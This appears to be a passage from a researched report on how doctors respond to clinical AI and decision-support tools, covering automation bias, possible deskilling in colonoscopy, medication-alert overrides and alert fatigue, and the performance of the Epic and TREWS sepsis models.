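An experiment can show aversion to algorithms in particular only if it presents the same correct advice as coming from a computer in some cases and from a colleague in others. Otherwise, a doctor who rejects the computer's advice might simply trust her own opinion over anyone else's. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave AI predictions too little weight, but nobody tested whether they would have given more weight to another radiologist's opinion.

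### When the clinician and the software are both wrong

In the example with 100 scans, each doctor and the software agree from the start in 70 cases, and both are wrong in 10 of those. These 10 are cases of false confirmation, in which the software's agreement reassures a clinician who has made a mistake, and nothing prompts her to look again. Reviewers who examine only overrides will never see these cases, because the clinician did what the software recommended.

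Agreement between a doctor and the software is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, the doctors are wrong in 30% of cases and the software in 20%, and when they agree they are right in 60 of 70 cases, or 86%. If their errors were independent, they would both be right in 56 of every 100 cases and both wrong in 6, so they would be right 90% of the time when they agreed. If the doctors made every error that the software made, both would be right in 70 cases and wrong in 20, and they would be right only 78% of the time when they agreed.

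A clinician and an algorithm are likely to make the same mistake when both rely on the same misleading evidence. A doctor who forgets to record a patient's recent trip to a country with malaria may get a reassuring second opinion from a language model that reads only her notes. Similarly, two good readers can miss the same tumour on a blurred scan.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a pilot study of general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) reports that wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 points and correct management plans by 29 points, but the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points. This average rise in confidence combines GPs who were wrong from the start with others who abandoned a right diagnosis, so it doesn't isolate the effect of false confirmation.

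Doctors sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis even when the software agrees with it. In the ear study, doctors changed 46 correct first diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI output. The software had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of these cases.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who depends on software may find it harder to recognise when the software is wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of this at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

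The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

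However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might inspect the bowel less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

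The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment distinguished only these two age groups. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affect the result. She also says it is unclear how the researchers selected patients, and notes that detection was low overall, at 25.7% for colonoscopies without AI against a US target of 35%.

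Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI, 25.3%, was also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Since randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The data also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues suggest, which is that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

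Even if AI caused the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without prompts, and a change of habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

Longer-term results from Japan are mixed. A letter in *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses an observational study in which doctors' detection without AI kept improving over three years, which suggests that they had not lost skill. But doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in colonoscopies without AI. The letter proposes that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two groups might also have differed in unmeasured ways.

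### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A remedy for automation bias can easily do harm by making doctors reject good advice. When doctors in the ear study replaced their own diagnosis with the software's, they were right 379 times and wrong 16 times. A warning that made them reject all 16 wrong recommendations would have preserved at most 13 correct first diagnoses. If it also made them reject 4% of the correct recommendations, they would have lost about 15 correct diagnoses.

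The simplest proposal is for doctors to record their own judgment before seeing the software's advice. Because the software has not influenced that judgment, agreement counts for more and disagreement is harder to overlook. Vinas and colleagues mention this order as an alternative to their own design but did not test it. The GPs in the skin study did give their diagnoses first, and wrong advice still lowered their performance by 24 points. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice from the start, but the study had no such group. Writing down an opinion could also make a doctor defend it against right advice. Recording it is better supported as a way for hospitals to measure how doctors respond to advice.

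The evidence for showing uncertainty is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

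That is a useful gain, though the trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three make the same mistake, the light will be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A case-by-case rating still seems more promising than the explanations that failed to expose biased predictions in the chest X-ray experiment.

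There is little evidence on whether training helps. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course and wrong advice still misled them, but Sánchez points out that without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the course helped. Training doctors on one tool's known errors, such as the fractures it most often misses, is different from a general course on language models. It is a sensible approach, but no good trial has tested it. The experiments with Lyndsay syndrome suggest that letting doctors learn from one patient at a time is not enough. A two-line summary of how many patients recovered with and without the drug would have made the problem much easier to see.

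Dratsch suggested in an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that doctors may rely less on wrong advice if they feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment did not test this.

Hospitals can also withhold advice in some cases. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse with AI predictions when the model was uncertain, so hiding those predictions might help. But the doctor must know when the software is withholding advice. If she thinks it found nothing, she may look less carefully, as the breast-screening readers did when the AI missed a cancer.

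The Polish study offers little support for the idea that regular sessions without AI preserve skills. After the software was introduced, doctors still performed nearly half of colonoscopies without it, and if the decline was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Such sessions do let a hospital check whether its doctors' unaided performance has changed, provided it also measured that performance before installing the software.

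## Overriding medication alerts

Suppose a 66-year-old man takes tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate, and his doctor prescribes sildenafil (Viagra). Both drugs can lower blood pressure, and together they may make him faint. His doctor works in one of the 36 primary care practices, all affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, that Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

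### From prescription to override

When a doctor orders sildenafil for a man who takes tamsulosin, the software checks it against his current medicines, using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. A match triggers an alert at one of three levels. Level 1 covers life-threatening interactions, and the doctor can't continue until she stops one of the drugs. Level 2 covers interactions likely to cause serious injury, including sildenafil with tamsulosin. This alert shows the type of interaction, a suggested action and a link to more detail, and she must either cancel the order or override the alert. Level 3 covers less serious interactions and appears without interrupting her.

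To override the alert, the prescriber picks a reason from a short list, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". The prescription then goes ahead. The software offers any relevant follow-up tests, but the prescriber decides whether to order them.

Doctors who override a medication alert and promise to take a precaution often don't follow through. Slight and colleagues looked at 121 otherwise acceptable overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, and found that the monitoring had taken place in only 43. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. When doctors wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, the patient had been taking both drugs long enough to support this in 63 of 78 cases.

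### How often reviewers agreed with the override

The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* include an outpatient study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, in which prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers checked 600 of these overrides and judged about half appropriate. The share judged appropriate varies widely across four other studies. Slight and colleagues looked at drug interaction alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers kidney alerts in the same 36 practices. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examines high-dose warnings in intensive care. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*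 (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh.

| Study | Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji, outpatients | Several | 600 | 53% |
| Slight and colleagues | Drug interaction | 496 | 68.2% |
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney function | 289 | 29.4% |
| Wong, Rehr and colleagues | High dose | 1,418 | 88.8% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Several | 307 | 79.5% |

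Part of the variation comes from the type of alert. In Nanji's outpatient study, reviewers agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which reviewers agreed with over 96% of overrides. A common valid reason for overriding was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

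The same reason, "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", is much weaker for a kidney alert, because a dose that was safe last year can build up in the body as the kidneys fail. In Cho and colleagues' study, prescribers gave this reason for 180 of the overrides, and reviewers accepted 58 of those. The reviewers looked at six months of kidney tests, the patient's notes and any substitutes the prescriber had tried. They mostly accepted overrides when kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the cut-off.

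The quality of the alerts matters at least as much. The practices in Cho and colleagues' study had already switched off alerts for mild kidney impairment, which removed many warnings that a prescriber could safely dismiss. Intensive care units in Boston got more such warnings when their hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that the commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. The review by Poly and colleagues lists 27% of kidney-alert overrides as appropriate under the old system and 87.5% under the new one. The doctors' judgment is unlikely to have improved that much. A hospital can also raise the share of appropriate overrides by installing worse alerts, and about half of the later overrides concerned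 electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the old system had no alerts.

Sampling also affects the results. Slight and colleagues drew their cases from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their figure of 68.2% may be too low for the practices as a whole. In the kidney study, though, reviewers agreed with frequent overriders almost as often as with the others (28.4% against 31.6%). Alsaidan and colleagues sampled most alert types in similar numbers, although 80% of all alerts in Riyadh were for duplicate drugs. Weighting each type by its share of overrides would raise their figure from 79.5% to about 87%.

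Differences between criteria are the hardest to explain. Nanji's outpatient study and the one by Slight and colleagues covered the same three years, and Nanji worked on both. Yet the review by Poly and colleagues lists 12% of interaction overrides as appropriate in Nanji's study and 68.2% in Slight's. It lists 62% for Nanji, Seger and colleagues' (2017) *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Slight and colleagues judged overrides largely by the pair of drugs, and they counted overrides for sildenafil with tamsulosin as inappropriate, apparently for every patient. A reviewer who starts from the patient's record might judge the same override appropriate if the patient had taken both drugs for years without feeling dizzy.

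Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, and the review reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. This shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were good. The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest rate for kidney alerts, although its table includes Nanji's 12%.

### What happened to the patients

Only five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. According to the review, all five found more of these events after inappropriate overrides.

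A study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston counted 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This is the sixfold increase that Wong, Rehr and colleagues cite. The reviewers who assessed the injuries did not know how their colleagues had classed the override, which makes the comparison more credible. However, they thought the drug was only a possible cause in 52 of the 56 events, many of which were abnormal heart tracings. One patient, whose tracing was already abnormal on admission, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor added trazodone to other medicines, and died a few days later. The reviewers judged that the drugs might have contributed.

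The rates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, because these were much more common than inappropriate ones. An intensive care patient may need a dangerous drug, which can cause an injury even when the doctor is right to prescribe it.

In their study of high doses, Wong, Rehr and colleagues report 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rates include only orders that reached the patient.

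| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 | 20 |
| Adverse drug events | 10 | 1 |

The rate of 5.0 therefore comes from one patient, who became confused while taking an antibiotic at a dose too high for their failing kidneys. If the 11 events had been distributed at random among the 811 orders given, the chance of at least one occurring among those 20 would have been about 24%. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. When all overrides are counted, including those for orders that patients never received, the rates were 0.6% after inappropriate overrides and 0.8% after appropriate ones.

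Other studies have found few cases of harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a review that identified seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care. Wong, Wright and colleagues found none after 43 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that doctors should never combine. With only 43 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

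In intensive care, nurses watch patients closely and doctors can stop a drug within hours, so these numbers may not apply elsewhere. If the man with the new sildenafil prescription faints at home, his doctor may never hear about it. But he is also far less ill than an intensive care patient and probably takes fewer drugs.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop reading alerts properly, including important ones, after seeing many unhelpful ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a shift from deliberate thinking to quick habit as alerts accumulate. In a study it cites, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The data were partly self-reported, and busier shifts may bring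 both more alerts and less attention.

In Riyadh, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines that doctors ordered for inpatients. Some alerts had little to do with safety. For example, a doctor who wanted 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and each addition could trigger a duplicate-drug warning. Doctors overrode 95.2% of all alerts. They left the reason as "no overridden reason selected" for more than a third of overrides, and about two-thirds of the reasons they typed themselves were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

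As with the imaginary sepsis alerts, a high override rate can reflect either good judgment or habit. The share of overrides that are appropriate can also mislead. Suppose two doctors each see 2,000 alerts, 100 of them correct, and each overrides 1,900. Doctor A reads every alert and overrides only the wrong ones. Doctor B accepts 100 at random without reading any.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
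| Overrides | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Appropriate overrides | 1,900 (100%) | 1,805 (95%) |
| Correct alerts accepted | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Doctor B's overrides are appropriate 95% of the time, a higher rate than most published results, yet she dismisses nearly every warning that matters. When most alerts are wrong, anyone who dismisses nearly all of them will usually be right. Reviewers therefore can't tell the two doctors apart from a sample of overrides alone. They have to find the correct alerts and count how many each doctor accepted.

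Park and colleagues sampled both accepted and overridden alerts in Seoul. Only 28 of the 382 alerts suited the patient. Doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those 28, even though 96% of all their overrides were justified.

Reading alerts carefully also takes time. If each alert takes ten seconds to read, Doctor A spends a little over three minutes for every correct one she finds. That time is well spent if the alert prevents a serious bleed, but not if she only learns that the patient already has a laxative. The hospital decides which alerts she gets, so it bears much of the responsibility for her habits.

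Alert fatigue doesn't fully explain why doctors override alerts. The interaction alerts that Slight and colleagues studied had been refined for years to remove false alarms, yet the reviewers disagreed with 158 of 496 overrides. Some of the doctors in those 158 cases may have thought the risk was smaller than the reviewers did.

### Removing and ranking alerts

The most direct remedy is to switch off alerts that doctors almost always override correctly. In the study of high doses, 429 of the 1,418 overrides were for continuous infusions, and reviewers agreed with 426 of them. Most of the infusion orders followed the hospital's guidelines. Switching off these alerts would have cut overrides by about 30%, but it would also have removed three alerts that doctors should have heeded.

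Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested a similar approach in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. In this trial, intensive care units switched at different times, in random order, to alerts only for drug interactions relevant to intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that across 9,887 patients the change reduced high-risk drug combinations by 12% to 14%. Doctors also monitored the remaining combinations better, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

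This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers measured which drugs patients received and not just how doctors answered the alerts. A 12% drop in risky combinations seems too small to shorten patients' stays much, so other improvements during the trial may have contributed to the shorter stays. Still, the result suggests that doctors can prescribe more safely when they see fewer, better-chosen warnings.

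The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. It also recommends dropping duplicate warnings for drugs that patients take only as needed, and interaction warnings for drugs in the same standard set of orders. This advice is sensible, but the guidance does not test it.

Ranking alerts by severity keeps the minor ones but stops them from interrupting the doctor. The Harvard practices, for example, used three levels. Doctors there accepted about 40% of Level 2 alerts, far more than in Riyadh, but the two places differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the ranking. According to the 2026 review of alert fatigue, the evidence for tiered alerts so far comes from single sites and shows only that they are feasible.

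A hospital can also use the patient's own data to hide an alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes software that checks whether a patient with a recorded allergy has since received the drug and, if so, explicitly records that the patient tolerates it. The doctor then needn't dismiss the same false allergy warning at every visit. This approach suits allergies well, but it would be risky for kidney alerts, because reviewers often rejected past tolerance as a reason for overriding them. It also depends on knowing what happened after the earlier dose, and a refill record doesn't show whether the patient took the tablets or developed a rash.

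### Hard stops and pharmacists

A hard stop is an alert that the prescriber can't override. The University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly complete hard stop against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The desired response was for the clinician not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians who got the hard stop responded this way to 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

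The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* reprints a comment in which Brian Strom, who led the trial, said the hard stop "actually hurt people".

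Four serious delays are a lot for a trial with 342 alerts, some of which went to the control group, even if all four patients were unharmed. The main result, that the alert stopped doctors from reordering a drug for ten minutes, also doesn't establish that fewer patients bled. A hard stop makes sense when practically no patient should have the order, such as a dose ten times too high. But a few patients did need both warfarin and this antibiotic, and their doctors needed a quick way past the alert.

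A pharmacist can provide that judgment because she can call the doctor and ask. In the study of high doses, 87% of inappropriate orders never reached the patient, compared with 37% of appropriate ones. Wong, Rehr and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses and other doctors caught many of the errors, but they did not record who stopped each order. If they are right, later checks prevented far more harm than the alerts did, and an override in a clinic without a pharmacist is more dangerous than the same override in intensive care.

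*Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (2026) describes an early hospital project with 109 pharmacist interventions, in which success depended mainly on when the pharmacist reviewed the order. A pharmacist can prevent an interaction only if she sees the order before the patient takes the drug.

### Machine-learning filters

Machine learning can predict which alerts a doctor will dismiss, so hospitals can hide or rewrite them. In a test on about 3.5 million medication alerts, a filter set to keep 99% of the alerts worth showing would have hidden 541 of every 1,000 alerts, including about one worth showing. Only 88 of the remaining 459 would have been worth showing, so doctors would still have dismissed about four in five of the alerts they saw.

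The main danger is training the filter on doctors' past responses. If tired doctors dismissed correct kidney alerts along with false ones, the filter will learn to hide both. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives this risk as a reason for caution, and notes that most filters have learned from a single organisation's data. It is safer to have people check the model's suggestions. VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that learned from two years of responses to alerts. The researchers used it to suggest better alert rules, which staff can accept or reject one by one.

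*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* reviewed ten studies of these filters and found that only two had put their alerts into hospital practice. None had tested its model on data from another hospital.

More recent results come from MedAware, a commercial system that looks for unusual prescriptions. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), Sheba Medical Center in Israel found that MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that these were five times more clinically relevant. Whether this is an improvement depends on the useful alerts that MedAware did not produce. If the old rules produced 10,000 alerts, 500 of them relevant, and "five times more relevant" refers to the share of alerts, MedAware would produce 100 alerts, 25 of them relevant. Doctors would waste much less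 time, but the hospital would need to know whether the other 475 relevant alerts had prevented any harm.

The two kinds of system may also catch different errors. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* also describes a study at two Boston medical centres, where the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of alerts clinically valid. A hospital that replaced its old rules with such a system would gain these warnings and lose others. It could identify the lost warnings by running the old rules silently for a few months and having a pharmacist review a sample of the alerts that doctors no longer see.

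## Overrides of sepsis alerts, scan readings and treatment advice in practice

A medication alert concerns an order the doctor has just written, so she already knows the subject. A sepsis alert may appear when she doesn't suspect sepsis, and the patient may not have developed it yet. Reviewers judging an override of a sepsis alert need to know what later happened to the patient, which hospitals often record poorly.

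### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

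These figures imply about 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert, of which 843 involved sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 88% of the time. The alerts also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, which doctors would have had to find themselves even if they followed every alert.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. The report seems to misread the model's AUROC of 0.63, which measures how well it ranks patients. By the counts above, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance for a condition as rare as sepsis.

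Epic had published better results for its sepsis model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about when sepsis began. The timing matters because the model also used antibiotic orders as predictors, so its score could rise after a doctor had started treatment, when dismissing an alert wouldn't harm the patient.

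*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

### What replaced it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own records, and it predicts sepsis as defined by international consensus. That definition requires signs of organ failure as well as a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A doctor who has read about "the Epic model" therefore needs to find out which version her hospital uses.

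Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of the model using 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Depending on the health system, the AUROC was 0.65–0.84 for the old version and 0.82–0.92 for the new one. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%, so a clinician who dismissed every alert from the new version would be wrong about up to roughly a quarter of them.

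The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. With those cut-offs, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. A doctor who changes hospitals has to relearn what a given score means.

The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the chance that a high score is correct depends on how far ahead one looks.

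| Sepsis begins within | Share of scores above the cut-off that were correct |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2–4% |
| 12 hours | 3–5% |
| The rest of the hospital stay | 13–26% |

Patients with long stays contribute many scores, so these shares don't describe the first alert a doctor sees. They still help her decide which actions to override. If her threshold for starting antibiotics is a 5% chance of sepsis, a 3% chance in the next 12 hours doesn't justify starting them now, but it may well justify rechecking vital signs in two hours.

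Among patients the model correctly flagged, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a test that tries to grow bacteria from a sample). This limits how much a normal examination can count against the alert. A patient who looks well at noon probably doesn't have advanced sepsis then, but many patients who will have it by six also look well at noon. Looking well therefore has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 for forecasting sepsis than for diagnosing it.

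The absence of an alert can also mislead clinicians. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before they had a usable score.

The study has a weakness that favours both the model and the doctors who dismiss its alerts. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a doctor dismisses an alert and orders nothing, and the patient dies of an infection that nobody recognised, the study records no sepsis and the override appears correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't measure whether the new version saves lives.

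### TREWS and the meaning of a dismissal

The best field data on how doctors respond to sepsis alerts come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins deployed at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. TREWS marked patients with an icon in the record instead of interrupting the doctor. Doctors who opened an alert saw the reasons for it and then stated whether they thought the patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 visits, and that clinicians judged 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged.

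The researchers later identified sepsis cases from the records. Clinicians had confirmed the alert for 71% of the sepsis patients whose alerts they judged.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis on later review | No sepsis | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (10,644) | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% |
| Dismissed (17,599) | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | about 87% |

The clinicians' judgments added useful information. Among the alerts they assessed, the chance of sepsis was about 27% overall, 51% if the clinician confirmed the alert and about 12% if she dismissed it. But 12% is still well above the 5% threshold for antibiotics used in the earlier examples. On these numbers, a clinician's dismissal can justify holding off on antibiotics, provided somebody reassesses the patient soon.

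Some of the 2,200 dismissals may have been right at the time, because clinicians were asked about the patient's present state and sepsis could have developed later. The review also relied partly on treatment orders, so confirming an alert could lead to orders that later made the confirmation seem right.

Clinicians were more likely to wrongly dismiss a sepsis alert if the patient was younger, lacked the usual signs, or was severely ill in a way that could have other explanations. They also made this mistake more often in the evening and at night. Emergency doctors and doctors who had recently used the tool made it less often. A clinician who is about to dismiss an alert at night because the patient has no fever therefore has some reason to examine the patient again first.

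### Why the mortality result doesn't settle the matter

The TREWS researchers also examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had antibiotics ordered almost two hours earlier, which could plausibly explain the lower mortality.

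Patients without a prompt confirmation include those whose doctor dismissed the alert, those whose doctor confirmed it after four hours, and those whose alert nobody opened. The result therefore doesn't show that dismissing an alert raises a patient's risk of death by about three points.

The patients also differed before anyone responded. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have a confusing picture and 20% die, and the doctor's response has no effect on who dies. If doctors promptly confirm 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the confusing ones, 160 of the 1,200 confirmed patients die (13.3%), as do 140 of the other 800 (17.5%). Prompt confirmation would appear to save about four lives per 100 patients, even though the whole difference comes from which patients were confirmed.

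The researchers adjusted for severity and other recorded differences, which removes part of this problem, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked or how busy the ward was that night. A team with time to answer an alert promptly probably also has time to notice a falling blood pressure.

The analysis covered only patients who had sepsis, so its result leaves out the benefit of the roughly 15,400 correct dismissals, which spared patients antibiotics they didn't need. The study supports looking at every alert promptly. It is much weaker evidence that a doctor who has looked and found a good reason to dismiss the alert should have treated the patient anyway.

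Randomisation avoids these problems, but it tests the alert as a whole, not the doctor's response to it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in one Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that mortality was 19% lower with an alert system. Hospitals that introduce an alert often train staff and reorganise sepsis care at the same time, which may account for some of that reduction.

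In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) contrasts TREWS with the first Epic model and thinks TREWS had better results in large part because clinicians helped design it. This is plausible, though he acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data and in what they predicted. A more ordinary explanation is that doctors had more reason to open TREWS alerts, because about one in four was right, compared with one in eight for the Epic model at Michigan. Mirugwe also calls the TREWS mortality study a trial, but it was observational.

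### Scan readings

Field studies give much better evidence of how often radiologists reject AI findings than of how often they are right to do so. For example, independent experts would have to reread the disputed scans in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study of lung-clot software to judge whether radiologists were right to reject the software's findings.

If leaving a clot untreated is ten times as bad as giving blood thinners needlessly, a radiologist's rejections of an algorithm's clot findings help overall only if more than about 91% of them are right. A hospital could easily mistake 85% for a good result, even though rejections at that rate would do more harm than good.

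A scan can at least be reread, because the image stays in the archive, whereas nobody can go back and observe how a patient with suspected sepsis was breathing at 3 p.m. A radiologist who doubts a finding can also ask a colleague to read the same scan within minutes, which is usually better than relying on her own confidence. Ideally, the second reader should give an opinion before learning what the software and the first reader concluded.

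Poor images can also make an algorithm less accurate. Mirugwe cites a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity was 87% when its developers validated it, but 60–80% in public health services in northern India, where its specificity was as low as 14%. It did worse there partly because the cameras in routine use, which don't require drops to widen the pupil, took poorer pictures.

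If 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, a program with 70% sensitivity and 14% specificity would flag 70 people with the disease and 774 without it. Only 8.3% of its positive results would be correct, so a positive result would make the disease slightly less likely than the 10% chance before the test. A person with an "all clear" would have a 19% chance of having the disease.

Clinicians should not try to correct this problem by overriding the program one patient at a time, because a clinician might sensibly reject nearly all its positive findings and still be falsely reassured by the negative ones. The clinic should stop using the program until someone has fixed the photographs or retrained it.

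### Switching antibiotics: a vignette study

Patients with serious infections often start antibiotics through a drip and later switch to tablets. Doctors disagree about when to switch, and software could help them decide. The evidence here comes from written cases, so it belongs with the experiments on right and wrong advice rather than the field studies above.

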